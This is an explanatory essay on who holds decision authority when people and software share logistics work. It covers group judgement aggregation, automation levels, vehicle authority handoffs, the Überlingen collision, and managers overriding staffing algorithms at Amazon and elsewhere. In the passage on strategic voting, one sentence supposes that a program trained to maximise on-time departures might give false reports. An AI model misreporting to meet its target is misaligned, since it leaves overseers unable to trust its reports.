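| Requirement | What it means for dispatch | Cost of relaxing it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure handles any combination of consistent reports | It may break down when reports conflict, as they do here |
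| Collective rationality | It answers every question without contradiction | It may give no verdict, or an inconsistent one |
| Anonymity | Every component's report has equal weight | It may neglect what some components know |
| Systematicity | Each answer depends only on the reports about that question, in the same way for every question | It may adopt an answer that most components reject |

One way to relax collective rationality is to require more than a bare majority. For *k* linked questions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* rules out contradictions. The dispatch system has three questions, counting the release itself, so all three components would have to agree on each answer. They don't all agree on any of the three, so the system would have no verdict when the doors were due to close.

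List and Pettit prefer to relax systematicity, for example by letting the answers on the conditions determine the answer on release. They oppose unequal weights partly on democratic grounds and partly because the group would lose information. The democratic argument is weak when one of the voters is a load-list program. A logistics firm might sensibly trust the booking page over a driver's remark if the page is up to date.

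### Is "the company decided" only shorthand?

An individualist will say that "the company held the trailer" is only a short way of saying that particular people, using particular programs, did things that kept it at the dock. List replies with an argument from explanation:

1. We cannot make sense of what some organised groups do without treating them as agents.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property. Physicists accept gravity on the same basis.
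3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that some groups are agents.

Economists do explain firms' behaviour as the pursuit of profit, and would find it hard to replace every such explanation with one about individual employees. But the dispatch example supports the argument less than it might seem to, because three reports and a counting rule explain the departure completely, and an individualist can include the rule without adding a group mind. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, similarly denies that the aggregation results make group agency irreducible to individual agency. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the theorem's requirements are neither a natural description of real groups nor binding on them.

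Moen objects, more practically, that people vote strategically. Suppose the software counts votes on the conditions, and the dock supervisor is sure that the depot is full. If he reports honestly, the trailer will leave. If he falsely reports that the load is incomplete, that condition fails by two to one and the trailer stays. The system now contains a judgement that the supervisor knows is false, and one has to look at his motives to understand how it got there. The objection is good wherever people care about the result. It has less force for a program with fixed rules, which has no stake in the outcome, although a program trained to maximise on-time departures might also give false reports.

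There is still a good answer to the claim that company decisions are mere shorthand. If every clerk and supervisor left and their successors worked under the same rules, it would still be true that the company holds trailers for 20 parcels or more, so this statement can't be shorthand for facts about the people who used to work there. An individualist could reply that it describes whoever fills the posts, but the posts exist only because of the company's rules, which is close to what French claimed. This answer supports the existence of collective decisions, which is enough for most questions about a late trailer, but it doesn't establish that the company is an agent in its own right.

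### Telling a decision from an undecided outcome

Even if rules can produce a collective decision, one still needs a way to tell such a decision from a result that merely happened. List and Pettit's example of a political party offers a clue. In January the party promises to cut taxes, and in June it promises to spend more on defence. When it considers other spending in September, its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say, so it has to keep them or revise them.

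This suggests a test. If two judgements or commitments accepted on behalf of the whole conflict, does the whole have a working process that can detect the conflict and change one of them, with authority over the parts involved? If so, its verdicts are collective decisions. If not, its parts may decide many things, but their combined result is not itself a decision.

| Case | Is there a verdict for the whole? | What can happen to a conflict? |
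|---|---|---|
| A firm's dispatch system | Yes, to release or hold | Software flags it, and the transport desk must resolve it |
| A chain of independent firms | No, each firm has its own | Each firm can correct its own plans, but nobody can correct them all |
| A traffic jam | No | There is no joint judgement to correct |

Suppose the dispatch system records that the load is complete, that the slot is open and that the trailer must stay. These three entries are inconsistent under the firm's rule. A simple check can flag the conflict, and the transport desk can then change one of the entries.

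In a chain of independent firms, a retailer may promise delivery on Wednesday while a haulier plans it for Thursday, and each firm's own records can still be consistent. A complaint might persuade one of them to change its plan, but neither has to settle on a single plan for both. Large swings in orders, discussed in a later section, can also arise in such chains without any firm choosing them. If the firms created a joint planning desk with power to bind them all, the chain would make collective decisions on the matters the desk controlled.

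In a traffic jam, every driver decides when to brake. The jam may clear when fewer cars arrive, but that does not correct a mistake.

The test concerns a capacity, so a firm, like a person, can overlook one contradiction and still pass. Passing does not by itself make a system an agent, because an agent also needs goals and the means to pursue them.

When the doors closed, the kettle and toaster were on the load list but not on the trailer, and the warehouse dealt with the mismatch by sending them on the 05:30 trailer. The warehouse therefore decided which parcels left on Tuesday evening and which waited. It did not decide to deliver the kettle and toaster on Thursday, because no step in the process compared the later trailer's arrival time with the retailer's promise.

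## Who has authority when people and machines disagree

The dock supervisor could not make the 19:30 trailer wait because he lacked decision authority, the right to have one's choice carried out. This is easy to confuse with ability, information and causal contribution. The loader was able to keep the doors open, because he was the one who shut them. The dock supervisor had information that the desk lacked, because he could see how the boxes were stacked. The packer with the 60-litre box contributed causally, because her choice used up the spare room. But none of these things gave them the right to decide when the trailer left.

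People can also hold authority they cannot use, as the shift supervisor did while he was bent over the conveyor. A program can hold authority too, as the labour-balancing program did once his two minutes to cancel had passed.

### Four stages of one warehouse task

Asking whether a task is automated is often too crude, because a program may do one part of it and a person another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The packer's move to the unloading doors divides up as follows:

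| Stage | What it involved | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Counting parcels waiting for packing and lorries at the inbound doors | Scanners and door sensors |
| Analysing it | Comparing the queues across the building | The labour-balancing program |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing to move one packer | The program, unless the supervisor cancelled |
| Acting | Walking to the doors and unloading | The packer |

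For the stage of selecting a decision, Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed with William Verplank in the 1970s. Applied to the same move, it runs like this:

| Level | What happens when the queues are out of balance |
|---|---|
| 1 | The supervisor works out what to do without help |
| 2 | The program lists all the possible moves |
| 3 | It narrows them down to a few |
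| 4 | It suggests one |
| 5 | It carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves |
| 6 | It carries out its choice unless the supervisor cancels in time |
| 7 | It carries out its choice and then informs the supervisor |
| 8 | It informs the supervisor only if asked |
| 9 | It informs the supervisor only if it selects to do so |
| 10 | It acts on its own and ignores the supervisor |

The labour-balancing program works at level 6, where it takes the supervisor's silence as consent. At level 5 that silence would have counted as a refusal, the fifth packer would have stayed, and the kettle would have been packed in time for its trailer. But on another evening, treating silence as a refusal might leave lorries queuing outside for an hour. In choosing between the two levels, the firm is partly deciding which mistake it would rather make when nobody is paying attention.

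The scale can also make a person's authority look greater than it is. At level 4 the supervisor would have made the decision himself, but if his screen showed only the two queues and not the 19:30 departure, he would probably have moved the packer too. The program would have shaped the result at the earlier stages. For this reason it helps to describe all four stages before saying who is in charge. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design first by its effects on how well people perform, and then by such things as the automation's reliability and the cost of a wrong decision. (When supervision really improves decisions is a question for a later section.)

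The level of automation can change during the day. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* examines systems in which the division of work changes during a task, and uses the term "invocation authority" for the power to make that change. A human operator or a computer can have this authority, or they can share it by suggesting changes and approving each other's suggestions. A supervisor who is allowed to switch off the labour-balancing program in the hour before a departure has invocation authority, even if he never assigns packers himself.

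### Central dispatch and bidding

A firm also has to divide authority between a control centre and its vehicles. Under central dispatch, one program assigns jobs to every vehicle, while under decentralised control the vehicles or their onboard programs allocate the jobs among themselves.

One way of doing this is the contract net, a bidding procedure that the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980:

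1. A component with a job to hand out, called the manager, announces it.
2. Each possible contractor checks whether it can do the job and may send a bid.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the job to the best one.
4. The winner does the job and reports the result.

A component can be the manager for one job and a contractor for another, because the roles are temporary. Authority is also divided, since contractors choose whether to bid and the manager chooses among the bids.

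In an invented example, two vans each have room for one more collection. A pharmacy and a garage both have parcels waiting, and each van's bid for a collection is the number of extra minutes it would take.

| | Pharmacy | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| Van 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Van 2 | 14 | 30 |

The manager announces the pharmacy first. Van 1 wins it with a bid of 10 minutes, which leaves Van 2 to take the garage at 30 minutes. The two jobs add 40 minutes in total. A central dispatcher with the same figures would compare complete plans, send Van 1 to the garage and Van 2 to the pharmacy, and add only 12 + 14 = 26 minutes.

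If an accident blocks the road to the garage and the central record does not yet show it, the dispatcher still sends Van 1 there. The drive now takes 45 minutes, so the plan takes 45 + 14 = 59 minutes, while bidding still takes 40. Central dispatch is therefore 14 minutes faster than bidding when its record is right and 19 minutes slower when the record is out of date.

Whoever sets the order of the announcements can also change which van goes where, even without awarding any jobs. If the manager had announced the garage first on the clear road, Van 1 would have won it with a bid of 12 minutes, Van 2 would have taken the pharmacy, and bidding would have matched the dispatcher's total of 26 minutes. With the road blocked, Van 2 would have won the garage with a bid of 30 minutes, Van 1 would have gone to the pharmacy, and the total would have been 40 minutes, the best available.

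From 2004 to 2012, the University of Bremen's Collaborative Research Centre 637 studied "autonomous control", under which parcels, containers and vehicles, or software representing them, steer themselves through a network. One of its methods was based on how computer networks route data. A parcel's software sends a request from site to site towards the destination, collecting information about connections. The software picks one of the routes it receives in reply and announces it, and vehicles use such announcements to plan their own trips. If conditions change, the software can cancel the route and choose again.

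The Bremen researchers' definition of autonomous control required components to have both the capability and the possibility of deciding for themselves, which is close to the distinction between ability and authority. A sensor and a processor can give a container the ability to pick a route, but it still needs a firm that will move it along that route. The researchers expected self-steering to be most useful in complex networks where conditions change quickly. In a small, stable network, a central planner can work out a good plan in advance, as a dispatcher can with two vans and a clear road.

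### Letting authority follow the better record

Central dispatch and bidding both fix the division of authority in advance, although the component with the best information can change within seconds. In *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*, Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026) propose reassigning authority while the system runs. Their World-Model-Aware Responsibility Framework is for sites where a central control system directs autonomous vehicles that share the space with conveyors, cranes and hand-operated stations. It shifts authority between the control system and the vehicle's software, whereas earlier work dealt almost entirely with shifts between a person and a machine.

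The framework places each meeting between a vehicle and a piece of equipment on two axes. One is the equipment's level of automation, and with it how much of its state the control system can observe. A highly automated crane that shares little data, perhaps because another manufacturer built it, counts as lower on this axis than its automation alone would suggest. The other axis is the current quality of the central world model for that equipment, meaning how recent and how consistent the record is. Together they give four zones:

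| Central record | Equipment | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Highly automated | The control system, and the vehicle follows its instructions |
| Good | Little automated | The vehicle, for the final approach, after which it reports back |
| Poor | Highly automated | The vehicle, which trusts its own sensors and must flag the problem |
| Poor | Little automated | Neither: the vehicle stops, raises an alarm and waits for clearance |

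A vehicle can pass from one zone to another as it moves or as the record ages. Markaj and colleagues give examples of conditions that trigger a handoff. Authority passes to the vehicle when

- it comes within a set distance of the equipment (θ),
- its sensor readings differ from the central record by more than a set amount (δ),
- the last central update is older than a set age (τ), or
- the equipment is manual or only semi-automated.

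Authority returns to the control system when the vehicle has finished at the equipment or detects a deadlock, in which the parties block each other and none can proceed. The receiving side must acknowledge every transfer.

Engineers usually describe deadlocks by what the vehicles are competing for, such as a stretch of aisle. Markaj and colleagues classify them by the state of authority instead:

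| Type | State of authority | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody has it, and both sides act on their own records | Stop and raise an alarm before either side commits |
| B | It is being transferred, and the receiver has not yet taken it up | An exchange of acknowledgements |
| C | It is held, but the holders act on world models that contradict each other | Reconcile the records, with sensors taking precedence close to the equipment |

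The framework was tested in a simulation. The control system sends two vehicles to the same semi-automated transfer point, which its record lists as ready, but the machinery there is still changing position and its interface does not report this. Without the framework, both vehicles commit to the transfer, the second at 12 seconds, and neither transfer is completed, which is a type C deadlock. With the framework, the first vehicle comes within the set distance at 7 seconds and receives authority. Its sensors show that the point is not ready, the central record is corrected, and the control system holds the second vehicle back. Both transfers are then completed.

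This is a single qualitative scenario with two vehicles and one transfer point, and the researchers set the thresholds by hand. They describe finding the right triggers and thresholds as the main open problem, and they assume that the mediator, the small program that assigns authority, works reliably. They got the same result when they reran the scenario over VDA 5050, a standard interface between control systems and automated vehicles. The rerun is useful evidence that the framework can be attached to existing equipment, but it does not show how often the framework would prevent a deadlock.

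The scenario also shows that the quality of a record is hard to measure, since the framework rated the central picture as good even though the entry that mattered was wrong. The rule that a nearby vehicle takes over prevented the deadlock, but a vehicle with a dirty sensor would take over in the same way and might replace a correct entry with a false one. It would also be useful to compare the framework with a simpler approach, such as making every vehicle confirm that a transfer point is ready before it commits.

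Still, the approach has an advantage for a firm that expects its vehicles to improve. Such a firm faces what Markaj and colleagues call a maturity trap, in which central control may be the safe choice today but a bottleneck in a few years, while full decentralisation may be unsafe now. Under their framework, engineers could give vehicles more authority as they improve by changing the thresholds, without rebuilding the system. This would also give a good deal of authority to the engineers who set the thresholds.

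### Opposite orders over Lake Constance

A handoff of authority can fail if one of the parties doesn't know about it. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard, after a ground controller and an onboard warning system gave one crew opposite orders.

The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. A Tupolev passenger jet with 69 people aboard and a Boeing freighter with two pilots were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a third aircraft on a different radio frequency.

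The Tupolev and the Boeing each carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and warns the crew of traffic. If a collision threatens, it then orders the pilots to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their first orders so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
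| 43 | | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew has begun to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | The crew reports its TCAS descent by radio | |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

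The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The crew continued to descend.

The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS orders would probably have prevented the collision on their own. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have done so if TCAS had not intervened. In a statement published with the appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, Switzerland pointed to a simulation in which the first TCAS orders kept the aircraft safely apart, provided both crews obeyed.

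The documents available to the crews did not give one clear answer on whether the controller's order or the TCAS order should have prevailed. The Tupolev's flight manual ranked controllers' instructions, together with looking out of the window, as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. But it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow its orders. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their best judgement. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it, but this guidance had no legal force for either aircraft.

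The rules for controllers had a different weakness. Once a crew reported a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller was not to change that aircraft's path. But the equipment did not send TCAS orders to the ground automatically, so he depended on the crew to tell him by radio. The Boeing's crew reported its manoeuvre 23 seconds after the order, and the controller, who was dealing with a third aircraft, did not take it in. His radar picture also lagged. When he told the Tupolev's crew about traffic at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already descended to about 35,600.

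This resembles a type C deadlock, since the parties were acting with authority on contradictory world models. But aircraft can't stop and wait for clearance, so which instruction takes priority has to be settled beforehand. BFU recommended that pilots be required to obey TCAS orders whatever a controller says before, during or after the order, unless obeying would be too dangerous. The case for this is strong because the other crew is probably receiving the matching order at the same moment, while the controller may not know about either order. BFU also recommended developing a way to send TCAS orders to controllers automatically, which would address both the controller's lack of information and the disputed priority.

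Russia disagreed with part of the analysis. In its statement in *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, it argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the order to climb, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. The traffic was no longer where he had reported it, but the crew had no simple way to be sure. The argument shows that a priority rule requires people to act against a plausible report from someone they normally obey, with only seconds to decide. Under the recommended rule, the crew would at least not have had to work out whose information was newer.

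### Many programs giving work to many people

In a ride-hailing network, many programs give work to many people at the same time, unlike at Überlingen, where two sources gave orders to one crew. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* describes algorithms that work together to match people in real time and set prices. In *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, published in *MIS Quarterly*, Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen (2025) used Uber's patents and interviews with drivers and passengers to examine how such a group of algorithms hands tasks to people.

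Stelmaszak and colleagues use the term "distributed delegation" for an arrangement in which several algorithms jointly delegate tasks, using inputs from several people. Delegating means passing on a task together with rights and responsibilities for its outcome. They divide the process into appraisal, distribution and coordination, all of which are collective and combine human and algorithmic contributions. For a single ride, this would roughly mean assessing the request and the available drivers, assigning the trip to one of them, and keeping driver and passenger coordinated until they meet.

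Their main finding is that the algorithms cannot delegate without people's inputs, which counts against theories that algorithms have become independent of humans. But supplying an input does not by itself give a person authority. A driver's phone can report a position that determines who gets the next trip, even if the driver would have preferred another. The driver has authority only where the system acts on the driver's choice, for example by letting drivers decline a trip. Likewise, a van in the bidding example would lose its share of the authority if the manager read its position and computed the bid itself.

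The evidence is limited. A patent describes what a company wants to protect, which is not necessarily what it runs. Interviews can show how drivers and passengers experience the system, but neither group can see all of the code that assigns trips.

### Authority exercised before the software runs

Before any program can recommend or delegate, people have to decide what it is for and which data it will use. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, followed this process at a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees ("LogisticsCorp"). The company was introducing software from a firm of about 50 people ("AnalyticsTech"). Sensors worn by workers and fixed around the building recorded movements, and the software identified activities such as walking, bending and lifting. It then calculated walking distances, waiting times and bottlenecks.

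Krzywdzinski and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the first, goal-setting, the company's central production managers took the lead. They wanted better data on work they had previously judged partly by gut feeling. But German law gives works councils, the elected representatives of employees, a right to approve technology that can monitor performance. After a trial at four sites, the two sides agreed that taking part would be voluntary, the data would be anonymous, and nobody would measure breaks or individual performance. Under the agreement, management had no authority to use the software to monitor workers in real time, although this was technically possible.

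The second phase was producing the data. Process engineers, the specialists who design how work flows through a site, consulted local managers and surveyed workers about awkward or slow steps. The engineers then decided who would wear sensors and where to put the fixed ones. Measurements ran for two weeks. Here the workers had real influence, because the results were useless without their cooperation. Engineers reported that workers who distrusted the measurements sometimes left off the wearables, removed sensors or deliberately slowed down. Workers at the site called themselves "lab rats", and those who accepted the project did so mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders. (How staff depart from a system's instructions once it is running is the subject of the next section.)

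In the third phase, when the data was used, that influence disappeared. The software produced charts, about 500 in one engineer's account of a typical project, but no recommendations. The engineers decided which patterns were problems and what to do about them, and local managers checked whether the proposals made sense for their sites. The results included shorter walking routes, packing machines at bottlenecks and new racking where people had to bend too much. Managers also intended to turn the best sites' figures into targets for the others. Workers took no part in these discussions, although they had helped to identify the problems.

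The central engineers gained the most authority, because they could now compare sites in detail and no longer needed workers' help to find improvements. It would therefore be misleading to say that the software took authority from managers. AnalyticsTech lost its early advantage because LogisticsCorp trained its own engineers and eventually licensed the software to use by itself.

Choices made this early can determine the outcome of a later disagreement. The labour-balancing program had no input for departure times, so the shift supervisor would have had to notice the omission himself within two minutes.

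The study covers one company in Germany, where employees have unusually strong rights. The researchers interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists in 16 interviews but heard from workers mainly in informal conversations during a two-day visit. They do not claim that the pattern is typical. Workers had a say in how the company collected the data but almost none in how it used them, which is more striking because the works council could block the technology.

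## How workers and managers depart from algorithmic instructions

Decision authority determines whose choice a firm is supposed to carry out, but it doesn't ensure that people follow instructions. The packer in the missed-trailer example took a 60-litre box instead of the recommended one, and some workers at LogisticsCorp didn't use their sensors.

People override algorithms for at least four reasons. A firm needs to know which one is at work, because each calls for a different response:

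| Reason | How it could explain the 60-litre box | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | One item has thicker packaging than the records list | Correct the records |
| Effort or complexity | The items fit the smaller box only in an awkward arrangement | Recommend an easier box from the start |
| Different incentives | Her supervisor counts boxes per hour, and nobody counts trailer space | Change what it counts |
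| Distrust | Last week her screen showed several boxes that were too small | Improve the recommendations, or show her how often they work |

The packer in the invented warehouse departed from the instructions to save effort, but the packing log would look the same for any of the four reasons. The reasons also overlap, since a packer under pressure to finish more boxes has more incentive to avoid an awkward arrangement. Researchers therefore have to infer the reasons from the circumstances in which people override instructions, or run experiments that vary a condition at random and measure how people respond.

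### Bigger boxes at Alibaba

A program at the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, told packers which items to put in which box and in what order. It was designed to waste as little box space as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages.

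Sun and colleagues propose two reasons why packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer dislikes the exact instruction, can't carry it out or chooses not to. Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that complexity is likely to matter when an order has many items or oddly shaped ones. Overall, the deviations made packing slower, presumably because packers often try the recommended box before fetching a larger one.

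The researchers then built an algorithm that uses machine learning to predict which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, and adjusts the instructions for these "targeted packages" in advance. They tested it by randomly assigning orders to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. The test covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to an earlier summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues.

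Workers switched to a larger box for 29.5 per cent of targeted packages under the original algorithm and 23.8 per cent under the new one. Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5 per cent. The time saving is the more useful result because an algorithm could eliminate switching by recommending the largest box for every package. The 4.5 per cent figure covers only the targeted packages, so the saving across the whole warehouse was smaller.

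Larger boxes use more cardboard, but Miller reports that shorter packing delays save more than the extra material costs, and that the algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year. Larger boxes also take up more room in vehicles, and the kettle and toaster were left off their trailer because it was ten litres short of space. A correct prediction would still have helped, because the load list would have allowed 60 litres for the other order and the shortage would have been clear before the loader reached the last row.

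### Supermarket orders moved to quieter days

It makes sense for a firm to predict overrides and plan around them when awkward instructions cause them. If people override the algorithm because it leaves out a cost, the firm can do better by adding that cost to the algorithm.

At one supermarket chain, for example, a replenishment system advised each store on what to order, and store managers could change the advice. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 combinations of item and store across five stores. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones.

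Suppose the system advises a delivery of 60 cases on Wednesday and 120 on Saturday, but the staff can shelve only 90 cases a day without overtime. The manager moves 30 cases from Saturday to Wednesday to avoid overtime on Saturday evening. If the system minimises only the cost of holding stock, its calculation includes the cost of holding those cases for three extra days but not the saving in overtime.

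Van Donselaar and colleagues found that managers' changes to the system's instructions varied with factors such as shelf space, uncertainty of demand and the size of a case relative to an item's average sales. They inferred that managers were accounting for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that come from keeping shelves full, both of which the system ignored. The managers' incentives differed from the system's objective, but store labour is also a cost to the chain, so the objective was largely at fault here.

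The researchers then used the managers' past changes to build a rule that adjusts the system's advice automatically. The rule spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. Such a rule can outperform the people it is based on because people are often right on average but inconsistent from day to day, and the rule applies their average judgment every time.

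The evidence on managers' motives is indirect. Nobody randomised their incentives, and the data would look much the same whether a manager wanted less work on Saturday or was saving the company money.

### When merchants' changes raised profit

Two field experiments at spare parts retailers measured how discretion affected profit when given to merchants, the employees who manage the product range. The experiments had opposite average results.

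| | Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) | Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decisions of a data-driven tool | The demand forecast that an inventory algorithm uses |
| Average effect on profit | Down 5.77% | Up 4.92% |
| Growth products | Profit rose | Profit rose, and by much more than for other products |
| Other products | Profit fell for mature and declining products | The effect depended on how much money the product made |

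Kesavan and Kushwaha published the earlier trial as *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, and the later one appeared as *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. The contrast may arise because people intervened at different stages. When merchants change a forecast, the algorithm still calculates the stock, but overriding the final decision bypasses that calculation. Neither trial compared the two kinds of change directly, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

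The trials had similar results for growth products. A part for a recent car model has a short sales history, so a forecasting program has little data to use, but a merchant may have heard from the supplier that demand is about to rise. In the later trial, the merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error for growth products from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. But only 521 of the 17,476 products in the trial were growth products, so they can't fully explain the higher profit.

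In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues also sort the products into ten equal groups by the previous year's gross margin. Merchants' changes raised profit in the three groups with the highest margins. They lowered it in the second-, third- and fourth-lowest groups, though the evidence for the second-lowest is weak, and had no clear effect in the other four. Kesavan and colleagues treat high margins as a reason for merchants to take more care, because those products make more money.

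Among established products, merchants overrode the forecast for 82 per cent of high-margin items and 79 per cent of low-margin ones, but only the high-margin changes were beneficial. How often people override an algorithm is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they should.

The appendix explains why even a well-informed merchant can make a forecast worse. Let ε be the algorithm's forecast error and η the merchant's adjustment. The new error is ε + η, and its variance, the usual measure of spread, is

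var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative when the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments also add variation of their own, var(η). They reduce the spread of errors only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always wrong by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half. The average squared error is 100. A merchant moves every forecast by 5 units and picks the right direction 60 per cent of the time. The error is then 5 units in 60 per cent of cases and 15 units in the other 40 per cent, so the average squared error rises to 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 225 = 105. She is right more often than wrong but still makes the forecasts slightly worse. To improve them, she would have to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

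The merchants' adjustments in the trial reduced the variance of the algorithm's errors. The adjustments had a variance of 2,361.16 and a covariance with the errors of −2,064.82, so the variance of the errors changed by 2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48.

Merchants' changes added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, even though they did not significantly improve forecast accuracy for either. A firm that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy would have missed that gain.

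### Trust in programs and in managers

Distrust is hard to separate from other reasons for overriding an algorithm, because it can be based on information. A packer who has repeatedly been told to use boxes that were too small has evidence that the program makes mistakes. Distrust is a separate reason only when it goes beyond what experience supports, for instance when someone ignores a program that is usually right because of one memorable mistake.

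How workers respond to algorithmic instructions also depends on who would otherwise give them. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a Chinese warehouse where workers thought work was assigned more fairly, and worked more productively, when an algorithm rather than a person seemed to be assigning it. Warehouse workers have reasons to be wary of a manager's discretion. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson report that workers in fulfilment centres think managers can strengthen or soften an algorithm's effect on them. When the data about a worker doesn't match what happened, one manager may look into the circumstances and another may ignore the mismatch. An override that helps a manager run a shift can therefore make work less predictable for the people on it.

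### Amazon's staffing software

Amazon ran into all of this in 2026, when it tested software that decides where warehouse employees should work. Business Insider first reported this in two articles, in June and July, based on internal documents and workplace chats on Slack. Other outlets then repeated its reporting.

The June report concerned Full Facility Load Balancing, a tool that compares staffing with package volumes across a building and recommends moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. It recalculates about every three minutes, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) says the pilot focused on employees who load packages into outbound carts. Internal documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million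 a year. Amazon called those figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

The July report was about managers who refused to go along with the software. The fullest retelling, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, also describes two related systems, DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records when support staff sign in. All three systems began as aids for managers. Some managers ignored the recommendations, and others asked engineers to turn off the automatic controls. Amazon also acknowledged in its own documents that some sites had assigned more staff than planned, hidden hours by editing time records and exploited loopholes in the system.

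Managers gave several reasons for objecting:

- The software recommended cutting staff after a brief dip in packages. As El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* notes, the volume could recover minutes later.
- It moved people away from urgent work, and managers could not reassign people who were idle.
- Employees could not receive new tasks while the different systems were synchronising.
- Staffing changes left packages circulating through the building instead of being processed the first time.
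- It did not know who was good at what. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man called Henry was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, a small woman of 67.

If these complaints were accurate, most concerned information the software lacked or faults in its design. The last is less clear, because the manager may have useful knowledge from watching both employees work or may be relying on a stereotype about age and build. Incentives also played a part. Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect productivity there, and a manager judged on one area has little reason to give up staff to help another. Hiding hours is harder to defend as a use of local knowledge, because a manager with a good reason for extra staff could record the hours openly.

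Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, which makes the software's staffing decisions binding, one warehouse manager asked colleagues to switch it off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily. newmoney's *Amazon* also reports this exchange. Planners still wanted more enforcement, and one planning document, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), contains the line "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon's measures of success for the year included fewer manual changes to staffing.

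Amazon told Business Insider that the central premise of the July story was wrong. It said that it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the software only gave them better information. According to the company, the problems were neither widespread nor persistent, and the Slack channel contained a handful of managers whose job there was to give feedback on a pilot. It added that some of the quoted material came from an early planning document that did not reflect how the system now worked.

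Much of this reply is compatible with the documents, since managers can make the final decision during a pilot while planners intend to limit that authority later. But the Slack exchange suggests that a manager at at least one site had to ask someone else to restore it. The messages are also weak evidence of how common such problems were, because managers who were happy with a recommendation had little reason to post in a feedback channel.

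### Can a firm measure accuracy without enforcement?

One of Amazon's documents offers a reason for enforcement that doesn't depend on managers being wrong. It holds that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing what it recommends. The argument runs as follows:

1. When managers are free to override, the results depend on both the quality of the algorithm and the managers' choices.
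2. Only general enforcement can separate the two.
3. So without general enforcement, a firm cannot tell how good the algorithm is.

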